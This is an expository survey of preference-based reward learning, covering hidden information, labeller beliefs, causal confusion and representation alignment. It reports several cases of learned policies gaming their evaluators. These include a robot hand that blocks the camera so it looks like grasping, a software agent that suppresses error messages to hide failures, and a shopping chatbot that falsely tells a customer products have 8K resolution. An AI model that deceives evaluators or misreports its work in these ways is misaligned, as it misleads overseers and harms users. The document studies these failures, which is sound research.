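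An algorithm can achieve a small worst-case loss without learning what the person wants. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this point about policies for allocating donor hearts. A guarantee for one set of available policies generally doesn't carry over to another, so its method is designed to estimate each stakeholder's priorities accurately enough to reuse them when the available policies change.

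## How do labellers fill in what a clip does not show?

The identifiability results assume that labellers see the full state in every clip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case in which they didn't. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The trained policy instead placed the hand between the camera and the object, which looked much like grasping in a flat image. People chose these clips, so the learned reward was higher for them and training produced more of them. OpenAI dealt with this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

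These labellers drew the wrong inference from what they saw, though they wanted the right thing and may well have noticed everything on the screen (overlooking visible details is a separate problem). Labellers can't avoid such inferences, because the camera may miss events during the clip and most clips stop before the task is over.

### Judging by what probably happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this into a preference model. The labeller sees an observation $o$, such as a video, and considers the sequences of states $s$ that could have produced it. The labeller gives each sequence a probability $B(s\mid o)$ and averages the returns $G(s)$:

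$$\bar G(o)=\sum_{s} B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

The usual logistic curve then turns the gap between two such averages into a choice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clip shows a robot arm carrying a cup behind a box and coming back empty. The arm has either put the cup down safely, which is worth 5, or dropped it, which is worth −10. A labeller who thinks a drop is 20% likely values the clip at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2. A second clip shows the arm leaving the cup where it was, which is worth 1. The labeller chooses the first clip 73% of the time, even if the arm did drop the cup. Someone who had seen the drop would choose the first clip about once in 60,000 answers.

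The standard algorithm doesn't account for the labeller's uncertainty. It matches the answers to the recorded states, which include what happened behind the box, and infers that placing the cup and dropping it are both worth 2.

This estimate may be fair at first. If the arm drops the cup 20% of the time, clips that look like this are worth 2 on average. Lang and colleagues note that a labeller who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would evaluate it correctly despite the missing information. But the policy changes during training. Since the learned reward is the same for placing and dropping, training does not discourage drops, and if dropping the cup is quicker, the robot will drop more cups. A labeller who still assumes 20% will keep valuing the clips at 2 when their average worth is close to −10.

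### Two ways for training to go wrong

Now suppose the arm can also take a detour and put the cup down in front of the box, in full view. The detour costs 2, so this success is worth 3. The learned returns depend on how suspicious the labeller is:

| What the arm does | True return | Learned return if labeller thinks a drop is 20% likely | Learned return if labeller thinks a drop is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
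| Places the cup out of sight | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Drops the cup out of sight | −10 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Takes the detour and places the cup in view | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leaves the cup alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the more suspicious labeller, the robot learns to take the detour, although placing the cup out of sight would be better. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The more trusting labeller removes the reason for the detour, but now a hidden drop has a higher learned return than a visible success. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the policy looks better to the labeller than the truly best policy does, and that the labeller overestimates its results by more than the best policy's. The term does not imply an intention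 to deceive.

They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever training on such choices produces the wrong policy. Let $J$ be a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average return the labeller would credit it with. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the labeller overestimates a behaviour, counting underestimates as zero, and $\bar E^-$ the average underestimate. Then

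$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^+-\bar E^-$$

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger than the best policy's. Compared with the best policy, labellers must therefore either overestimate the trained policy more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same states always produce the same observation. It doesn't limit how bad the trained policy can be.

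Lang and colleagues give two examples in which a software agent installs two packages and a person reads its log. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages. If the log has no message about the second package, the reader has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. A reader who rarely suspects a hidden failure teaches the agent to suppress errors. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can turn on detailed logging, which the reader dislikes. A reader who tends to assume that a missing message means the agent skipped the installation teaches it to turn on detailed logging anyway.

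Simulations of both examples used a program in place of the reader. In the first example, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the theory predicted. In the second, there were four exceptions. The simulations confirm the calculations but don't show how suspicious real readers are.

### Working back from the labeller's beliefs

An algorithm that knew how likely the labeller thought each hidden event was could interpret the choices differently. In the cup example, it would know that the labeller gave a drop a 20% chance, so the choices tell it that

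$$0.8x+0.2y=2$$

where $x$ is the worth of placing the cup and $y$ is the worth of dropping it. (The clip of the arm leaving the cup alone, worth 1, fixes the zero point.) The true values, 5 and −10, satisfy this equation. So do 2.5 and 0, and so do 0 and 10, which would make dropping cups the goal. No number of answers about these two clips can rule out the wrong solutions.

A clip in which the arm places the cup in view solves the problem, provided the algorithm is given the reward lost to the detour and the fact that the labeller values a placed cup equally in both positions. This clip establishes that $x$ is 5, so $y$ must be (2 − 4)/0.2 = −10. Although the labeller has never seen a drop, the algorithm can calculate how bad one would be from how much the possibility lowers the value of the clip that hides the outcome.

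Lang and colleagues prove the general condition for recovering returns from a labeller's choices. They define the ambiguity as the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that leave the labeller's average for every observation unchanged. If the only such change is zero, the choices determine the returns up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. The example with detailed logging meets this condition. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the choices determine only an average of the returns in the two cases. A reward function that gives an enormous reward to successes with errors suppressed, and a correspondingly low one to other successes, fits the choices perfectly.

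In four simulated cases, standard learning never found the best policy, while learning that accounted for the labeller's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the choices were still ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also show that a reward function consistent with both the choices and the beliefs can lead to a worse policy than standard learning, which ignores the beliefs.

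Small mistakes about the labeller's beliefs do limited damage if there is no ambiguity. If the algorithm assumed a 25% chance of a drop instead of 20%, it would infer that a drop is worth −7 instead of −10, and the robot would still learn to avoid drops. If it assumed 10%, it would infer −25. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors of this kind always lead to small errors in the inferred returns, although how small depends on the task.

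The bigger difficulty is finding out what the labeller believes. Nobody watching a robot assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of states, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The labeller thinks each feature is present to some degree, and the value of a clip is found by multiplying each degree by how much the labeller likes that feature, then adding the results. If an algorithm took into account that people watching the robot hand believed it had grasped the ball, it could attribute their approval to grasping instead of to holding the hand in front of the ball, and the robot would then learn the right goal even from the misleading clips.

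For this to work, the labeller's beliefs need to vary enough across the clips. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who evaluates pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If the person notices no flaws in the other pieces either, the feedback contains no information about flaws, and a reward function that favours them fits it just as well. Adding one piece of code with an obvious flaw fixes this even though the person still misses the hidden one, but the algorithm has to know which flaw the person missed.

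They suggest getting this knowledge from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. Its internal features might be rich enough to express whatever features people use, in which case nobody would have to list them by hand. They present this as a preliminary proposal and haven't tested it. Most of their theory assumes that people can say exactly how much each clip is worth, and it covers choices between clips only in a special case.

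### When the algorithm has to guess too

In all these examples, the recording contains what the labeller couldn't see. Often the algorithm doesn't have the full state either. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse this situation in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. They assume that the choices follow the correct probabilities of the hidden states, given everything observed so far. The algorithm has to estimate those probabilities using a model of the environment learned from data. Under this assumption, the labels are as good as the available information allows, and any errors in inferring the hidden states come from the algorithm.

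The error in the learned reward can be divided into three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and it shrinks as people make more of them. The second comes from a flawed model of the environment, and more comparisons don't reduce it. The third comes from the penalty that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons contain little information about some features.

The flawed model can be a serious problem because the algorithm updates its estimate of the hidden state at every step, and each update adds a new error to the old ones. Zolnouri and Cayci show that the expected error stays below

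$$\frac{c}{1-\alpha}$$

where $c$ measures the error added in one step and $\alpha$ measures how strongly errors carry over. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the accumulated error is at most twice $c$. If it is 0.9, it can be ten times $c$.

The guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 1, which means that the effects of past states must fade fairly quickly. The cup behind the box doesn't meet this condition if a broken cup stays broken and an intact one stays intact, because $\alpha$ is then at least 1. The estimates might still be accurate, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the guarantee doesn't cover lasting hidden damage, which is what one would most want the algorithm to get right.

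### What would the agent do next?

Even when a clip shows everything that happens during it, the labeller is left to imagine what comes next. Knox and colleagues assume in their regret model that labellers imagine perfect behaviour, while Cho and colleagues measure regret against the policy that produced the clip. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that labellers use their own idea of what the agent can do.

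In their example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road away from it. One clip shows the car driving perfectly along the cliff, and the other shows it taking the safe road. The cliff road is better if the car can repeat the performance and keep driving well after the clip ends, but the long road is better if the car sometimes swerves.

Their preference model has the same form as the regret model, but it replaces the perfect policy with $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy the labeller expects the agent to follow after training. It scores a clip by adding up the advantages of its actions. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what $\pi_{\text{belief}}$ would do on average in the same state, if the agent follows $\pi_{\text{belief}}$ afterwards. (The full version also includes a discount factor and a temperature.)

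Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cliff road is worth 10 if the car arrives and −100 if it falls, and that the long road is worth 6. A labeller who expects the car to fall 1% of the time values the cliff road at 8.9 and chooses it 95% of the time. If the trained car actually falls 10% of the time, the cliff road is worth −1, much less than the long road. A labeller can also be too pessimistic. Someone who expects a 10% chance of falling from a car that never falls will choose the long road, which is worth 4 points less.

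Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that would lead a labeller, given a fixed set of clip pairs, to give the answers that produce the best policy the agent can reach. If the labeller could give unlimited answers without error and the agent could learn any policy, the ideal would be to assume perfect behaviour, as the regret model does. With limited data, a weak network or unreliable motors, the ideal may be to assume less than perfect behaviour. This ideal is a theoretical reference point that nobody can compute in practice.

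They then limit how much a wrong belief can cost. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the return of the trained policy, $J$, satisfies

$$J\ \ge\ J^{*}-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J^{*}$ is the return with ideal beliefs and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The overconfident labeller above misjudges the cliff road by 9.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 99, while the actual loss is 7. The bound is so loose here because it allows for an agent that faces the same bad decision at every step.

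The proof covers single-step clips, choices without random errors and an agent that can store a separate decision for each state. For several misjudged actions, Dandekar and colleagues replace $\delta$ with the largest misjudgement. This seems too optimistic if two errors concern the same state. A labeller who overrates one road by 2 and underrates the other by 2 can reverse a true gap of 3, which is larger than either error.

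### Testing wrong beliefs on a grid

Their simulations used a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent's limitation was a fixed rate of random moves that no training could remove. A synthetic labeller compared routes on the assumption that the agent had some rate of random moves, which could be the wrong one. These are the average returns of the trained agents:

| Random moves the labeller expected | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
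|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, for which assuming perfect control worked better. Dandekar and colleagues emphasise the two agents on the right, where a labeller who assumed perfect control encouraged the agent to walk close to the cliffs. But this mistake lowered the result by only about 0.4 and 1.1 points, while expecting random moves from an agent that made none lowered it by between 4.4 and 6.2. On this grid, too little confidence in the agent did more harm than too much, although this presumably depends on how much of the route runs near a cliff and how bad a fall is.

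### Does seeing a crash change people's choices?

The simulations assume that labellers think about what the agent can do. To test this, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car and randomly assigned them to three groups. Before comparing clips, one group watched the car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake successfully. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no introductory video. The researchers told participants in the instructions that their answers would help improve the car, so that they would think about what it might learn instead of just rating the clips.

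Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route for the same length of time, but one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. In one pair, one car safely overtook a slow vehicle and the other stayed behind it. Nothing went wrong in any of these clips, so a visible failure could not explain a preference for caution.

The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, which left 146, and then randomly removed a few more so that each group had 46. They used only the answers that people gave with extremely high confidence and averaged these for each person.

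| Groups compared | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|
| Crash video and good-driving video | 0.015 |
| Crash video and no video | 0.229 |
| Good-driving video and no video | 0.847 |

People who had watched the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had watched good driving. Dandekar and colleagues describe the effect as small (a Cliff's delta of 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would have the more cautious average answer about two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video, so we can't tell from the study whether the crash video, the good-driving video or both shifted the answers.

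The experiment shows that what people see before they label can change their choices, but it's less clear that it does so by changing their beliefs about the car. A video of a crash might also remind people how bad crashes are and make them value safety more, whatever they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues tried to check this by asking participants which skills the car should learn and having the language model GPT-4 rate how safe the answers made the car sound. People who had seen the crash gave answers with lower ratings. But anyone who has just watched a car drift out of its lane and crash will say that it needs to learn to stay in its lane, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right. One way to test this would be to show the same crash with a different car and check whether the effect disappears.

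The algorithm should learn a different reward if the video changed what people value, but it should change only its plan if the video just changed what they expect from the car.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers representative clips of the agent's current policy during training, so that their expectations stay realistic. But in their own theory, what matters is how good the agent will be after training. An early policy usually drives much worse than the final one, so labellers who take it as a guide may expect too little, and expecting too little was the more harmful mistake on the grid.

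### Separating goals from beliefs

An algorithm could try to estimate what labellers expect instead of correcting it, as Marklund and Van Roy do in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Their bootstrapped return, introduced earlier, is the reward within the clip plus $V$, the future reward the labeller expects after it. The algorithm learns both the reward function and $V$ from the choices, then trains the agent on the reward function alone.

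In one example, a robot on a grid loses 1 point per move until it reaches a treasure on the right. One clip shows a single move to the left edge, and the other shows two moves towards the treasure. The first clip always has the higher partial return, because it loses 1 point rather than 2. A labeller who knows that the left edge is a dead end will favour the second clip. But a labeller who wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right will favour the first, because that move seems to bring the robot close to the treasure.

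If the algorithm assumes that people judge by regret and know how the grid works, it can explain the mistaken labeller's choice only by a large reward at the left edge, so it will send the robot there. If it assumes that people judge by bootstrapped return, it can instead attribute the choice to a mistaken expectation. It can tell these explanations apart because a reward counts whenever the robot acts in a state during the clip, while an expectation counts only for the state in which the clip ends. If labellers prefer clips that end at the left edge but don't care whether the robot passes through it, they expect high reward to follow from the edge, but the edge itself has no reward.

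Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated labellers on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One knew the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side, so this labeller valued all the corners highly. The two made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both.

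Learning the rewards to a typical error of 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest, took roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips. That is a lot for a world with 25 cells, and nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for an entire Atari game. The test was deliberately hard because it left out pairs of clips that end in the same state, for which the labellers' expectations cancel and learning is faster. Learning slowed considerably when those expectations were made larger relative to the rewards.

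The method also works if people judge by partial return, because $V$ can be zero everywhere. If they judge by regret, it recovers the right goals only if they understand how the environment works. These claims assume unlimited data. The main theorem also assumes that labellers expect the effects of a clip to wear off eventually, which doesn't fit clips with permanent effects, such as a car going over a cliff.

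In this model, $V$ can reflect any belief about the future, whether it concerns how the world works or how well the agent will behave. It could therefore account for the overconfidence of a labeller who expects the car to drive perfectly after the clip ends. But it cannot represent doubts about the clip itself. For example, a labeller might reject a successful overtaking manoeuvre because the car could fail the next time it tries. Since the manoeuvre left the car further ahead, the algorithm may infer that the labeller dislikes overtaking. The driving clips in Dandekar and colleagues' study were designed to raise both kinds of doubt.

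Misreading events also causes errors. If people wrongly think a robot hand is holding a ball throughout a clip, their approval will count partly as reward for the middle states, and $V$ can include only the part that depends on the last state.

### Replacing the forecast with an outcome

A third option is to let labellers see what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise people on what to buy. When training used feedback given straight after the conversation, the chatbot learned to make products sound better than they were. It told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. Satisfaction ratings rose during training, but the benefit to users fell until they would have been better off buying nothing.

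Liang and colleagues then had a second model simulate the purchase and its result before the evaluator gave feedback. With this change, both satisfaction and actual benefit rose. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot no longer got better feedback by exaggerating. A language model played the user during training, but people in a separate study also did better with the chatbot trained this way.

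Simulating the rest of the episode could also work for clips of a robot, but Liang and colleagues tested this approach only on chatbots. The simulation would also have to assume a policy for the robot after the clip, which raises Dandekar and colleagues' question of how capable the agent will be.

### When a hopeful state becomes a goal

If the algorithm ignores people's expectations, it may treat being close to a goal as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the follow-up to Marklund and Van Roy's paper, shows how badly this can turn out in a world with only three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where nothing happens. Occasionally it can enter a preparatory state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to the goal, which earns a large reward and sends it back to the ordinary state.

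Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent waits an average of 50 steps for each chance. Its best policy is to go straight through the preparatory state every time, which earns about 0.37 points per step on average. A labeller who understands all this will value the preparatory state highly, because the goal is only one move away:

| State | True reward | Value to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
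| Preparatory | −1 | 18.3 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.6 |

If the labeller compares single moves from the same starting state, and the algorithm assumes partial return and a reward that depends only on the state, the learned reward equals the right-hand column plus a constant. An agent trained on it will enter the preparatory state and stay there, collecting 18.3 points of learned reward per step, instead of going back to the end of the queue. Its true reward is a loss of 1 point per step for ever, the worst possible result in this world. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of true reward and value. Even a small share of value causes the failure if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough.

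This is much worse than mistaking advantage for reward, which often leaves the best policy unchanged. Staying in the preparatory state is a bad decision, so it has an advantage of about −1.4, and an agent trained on advantages would move on to the goal. The value of a state includes no penalty for staying there.

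## What happens when the model represents a behaviour differently from the labeller?

The labellers in the last section misinterpreted the clips. But even when a labeller interprets every clip correctly and chooses exactly as the preference model predicts, the algorithm can learn the wrong reward. It receives only the choices and must infer which features of the clips they depended on. If an irrelevant feature varies with the one the labeller cares about, both explain the choices equally well.

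Researchers speak of causal confusion when a model relies on the irrelevant feature. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give the example of a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the clips show the spoon in front of the patient's face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $x$ is the spoon's position on a line running from front to back through the mouth, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The labeller wants the spoon at the mouth, so the true reward is $-|x|$. The model learns $x$ instead:

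| Spoon's position | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units in front of the mouth | −3 | −3 |
| 1 unit in front | −1 | −1 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 2 units behind | −2 | 2 |

If the labelled clips cover only the first three rows, the two reward functions predict the same probability for every choice. Both predict that the labeller picks a spoon 1 unit away over one 3 units away 88% of the time, and testing on held-out clips of the same kind reveals no error. Training the policy then moves the spoon towards the position with the highest learned reward, past the mouth and behind the head. This optimisation makes the two features differ even if the robot, the patient and the room stay the same.

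The data contain no comparisons with the spoon behind the head, and a few of these would reveal the error. The problem therefore differs from a failure of identifiability, which would persist even if the labeller answered every possible question.

A policy can make the same kind of mistake with a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training and agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. So before attributing a bad policy to the learned reward, one has to check that the reward scores that policy too highly.

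### Accurate predictions, failed policies

Tien and colleagues made that check in three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, the feeding robot, and a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. They used 324 trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward. The policy took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, so the trajectories ranged from expert to useless. A program labelled every pair without error, producing 52,326 comparisons, almost ten times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game.

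| Task | Held-out choices predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on true reward | Success of policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a higher return under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did (277 against 124 for feeding). The problem was therefore in the learned reward, not in how well the reinforcement learning algorithm optimised it.

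The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the labelled clips, joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward, so the model gave it a small positive weight. Spinning made joint speed so high that, even with this small weight, the model predicted more reward for spinning than for proper reaching. Yet the same model had correctly ranked a clip of the arm reaching the target above one of a folded arm.

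Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what made the confusion worse:

- Irrelevant inputs did a lot of harm in the reaching task. The more joint angles and speeds the model received, the worse the policy did. Removing such inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because its confusion concerned the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is relevant.
- Missing inputs were just as serious. In a separate comparison, the feeding robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model received information about the food and 4% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so a reward model may need information that the policy can do without.
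- Some features were too complicated to learn. A scratch requires contact at a new spot without too much force. The model had all the measurements it needed to detect this, but it learned to do so only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated a scratch.

Random errors in the labels also made the policies much worse, even when the errors followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In theory, such errors can reveal how large the gaps in reward are, but here errors in about 3% of the labels were enough to harm the policies. Skipping every pair in which both clips were poor caused similar harm, presumably because the model then learned less about what makes one poor behaviour worse than another.

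Accuracy on held-out choices did not reveal this, and some models that predicted 99.5% of choices led to worse policies than models that predicted 98.5%. Even the EPIC distance from the true reward depended on which behaviour the researchers used to measure it. On the labelled behaviour, a feeding reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the behaviour that the policies later produced (0.164 against 0.130).

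More data raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, but success at scratching never rose above about 1%. Larger networks didn't reliably help, and a penalty for straying from the labelled behaviour made results worse. The researchers also tried the usual remedy of collecting new comparisons as the policy improves, but the policy was still poor after 50 rounds. They describe this test as preliminary.

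A program with the correct reward supplied all the labels, so the failure can occur without human error, but the study can't show how common it is with real labellers. The correlations also depend on how the clips were made. Clips from an expert policy disturbed by random actions may contain different correlations from clips of a policy that is still learning.

### Size or colour?

New objects, as well as optimisation, can separate two features that matched in every comparison. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who wants a robot to pick up a large box for storing toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. Let size and colour each be 1 for the large red box and 0 for the small blue one. If the person's reward gives size a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 0, the reward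 gap between the boxes is 2. A learned reward with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 gives the same gap, so it fits the choices equally well. But when the robot meets a large blue box and a small red one, the large box scores 2 higher under the true reward, while the small one scores 1 higher under the learned reward.

The researchers built this situation with simulated cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and for the test they swapped the colours. A program produced 1,000 choices per task. When the reward model took images as input, it ranked these shares of the test pairs correctly:

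| Task | One model per task, original colours | One model per task, swapped | One model for all tasks, swapped | One model for all tasks with reasons, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 5% means the model had learned colour almost perfectly. The confusion was milder when the input was a list of numbers describing the scene, and the lowest score after the swap was then 54%. Images give the model more irrelevant features to learn from.

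Training one model on all four tasks helped because the larger cube was red in two and blue in the other two. The last column shows the effect of adding a reason to each choice. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. The method splits each clip's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, then trains the model so that the first part explains the choice and the remainder contributes equally to both clips.

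In this test, every reason was "the cube is larger", which comes close to giving the model the answer. A second test used more varied reasons, and the irrelevant feature was the colour of the background. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds in two pushing tasks, accuracy was 23% and 11% without reasons and 79% and 90% with them. A program wrote these reasons too, based on the parts of the reward that differed most between the clips. People may give vaguer or wrong reasons, which Hwang and colleagues haven't tested.

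A reward model's features can be wrong in other ways. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes features that are missing, irrelevant, or at the wrong level of abstraction, such as "distance to the laptop" when the person wants the robot to avoid all electronics. It tested an earlier method that can only add features in simple simulated navigation tasks, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). The method scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, 0.95 when one was irrelevant and 0.59 when one was too narrow. The irrelevant feature did far less harm here than in the reaching task. One likely reason is that these rewards were weighted sums of a few named features, learned from demonstrations, whereas Tien and colleagues trained a neural network on choices.

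The paper's method fixes all three kinds of error through spoken corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" To give such a correction, people have to notice which feature is wrong and put it into words.

### Which two of these three are most alike?

A labeller can answer a similarity question without naming a feature. They watch three behaviours and pick the two most alike, and the researcher checks whether the model's representations of those two are closer to each other than to the third. Suppose the labeller groups two clips because both keep a mug away from a laptop. If the model places one of them nearer to a clip in which the mug passes over the laptop, it represents the clips differently from the labeller. Random guessing would match the labeller's choice a third of the time.

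Using three clips lets people judge relative similarity, which they do better than deciding whether two clips are similar. With only two clips, they would need a threshold for what counts as similar.

The answers can also train the representation. Let $\phi$ be the function that turns a behaviour into a list of numbers, and let $d$ be the squared distance between two such lists. If the labeller says that A and P belong together and N is the odd one out, the triplet loss is

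$$L(A,P,N)=\max\left(d(A,P)-d(A,N)+\alpha,\ 0\right)$$

The loss is zero once N is at least a margin $\alpha$ further from A than P is. Otherwise, training pulls A and P together and pushes N away from A. Since A and P are interchangeable, the method adds a second loss in which they swap places.

Suppose the labeller groups A with P, the margin is 1, and the model places A at (0, 0), P at (2, 0) and N at (0, 1). After training, it places P at (1, 0) and N at (0, 2):

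| | $d(A,P)$ | $d(A,N)$ | $d(P,N)$ | $L(A,P,N)$ | $L(P,A,N)$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 − 5 + 1 = 0 | 4 |
| After | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before training, the model has A and N as the closest pair, which contradicts the labeller. Afterwards it has A and P.

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used this loss to learn a representation, then learned a reward function on top of it from ordinary choices between two behaviours. In simulation, a program answered the similarity questions using four features, such as the distance between a robot arm's gripper and a laptop. The model had to learn those features from 2,037 raw numbers per trajectory. With 1,000 similarity answers, rewards built on its representation predicted held-out choices better than those built on any of the alternatives. With 100 answers, it did no better on the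 robot arm than a network with random weights.

Surprisingly, that random network often did better than networks that had learned their representation from preference choices, even choices reflecting many different reward functions. The researchers suggest that those networks had learned features that were only correlated with the right ones, which is worse than starting with no bias.

They also tested the method on ten real people, mostly with technical backgrounds. Each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm and then made 100 choices according to an assigned scenario. In one scenario, the robot should stay high above the table to avoid smoke in the kitchen. The representation learned from everyone's similarity answers predicted the two relevant features twice as well as the random network did. It also led to better predictions of people's choices (p = 0.025), including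 those of a person who had contributed no similarity answers (p = 0.043).

The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants said their answers depended on the camera angle, and some struggled to decide which clips were most alike when both features differed. Bobu and colleagues had also told participants which two features mattered, and they acknowledge this almost "engineered" the representation they were trying to measure. The study tested predictions of choices and did not train any policies on the learned rewards.

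### From similarity to behaviour

In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies, but only with a simulated labeller. In their main task, a robot arm pushes two objects to a goal area, and the labeller wants them pushed together instead of one at a time. An ordinary reward model, trained on 150 rankings of three videos each, gave high rewards to a video that the labeller disliked. Policies trained on that model succeeded no more than about 10% of the time. Their own method used the same rankings to train only the representation, and its policies succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as those trained on the true reward.

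Maps of which parts of the image influenced each model suggest why. The ordinary model responded strongly to the background and the robot's own arm, while the other responded mainly to the objects and the goal. Doubling the number of rankings to 300 made the ordinary model respond slightly more to the objects, but its policies still did much worse than the other model's. The ordinary model had been reasonably competitive in a simpler two-dimensional version of the task.

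The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers' method had ten expert demonstrations and the ordinary reward model had none. The method calculates reward by matching frames of the robot's video to frames of an expert's, with a higher reward the closer the matched frames are in the representation. The demonstrations alone can't explain the result, since the same matching procedure also failed with several standard image representations. But nobody tested an ordinary reward model that also had the demonstrations.

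The training questions also differed from those in *SIRL*. Tian and colleagues define alignment by which videos the person considers alike, but their simulated labeller ranked each set of three videos by true reward. The algorithm then treated the best video as more similar to the second best than to the worst. A person judging similarity could answer differently. A video in which the robot pushes the objects together but stops just short of the goal may look almost the same as one that reaches it, yet have a much lower reward. The 70% is therefore evidence for learning a representation from preferences, but it doesn't show that similarity judgements would work as well.

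### Learning from what people try out

Answering hundreds of similarity questions is tedious. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) instead uses data that people produce anyway while customising a robot. Twenty-five participants designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find lost items. They chose sounds, head movements and videos for its screen from a library of thousands, browsing up to a hundred options at a time and trying some on the robot.

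The method assumes that the options someone tries have something in common, and that the options they ignore do too. It forms triplets from two options in one group and one in the other, then applies the same triplet loss. Participants tried about 73 options each and spent nine seconds on each one, while picking a favourite from three took 27 seconds.

To test the features, the researchers asked 42 other people to rank signals. Features learned partly from exploration predicted held-out rankings best for videos and sounds, but did no better than a random network for head movements. With a simpler reward model, a weighted sum of the features, the version of the method that used only exploration data came first in one of 15 comparisons. The two versions that also learned to reconstruct the signals from their features came first in 12. The combined total of 13 overstates the value of the exploration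 data because it counts three versions of the method.

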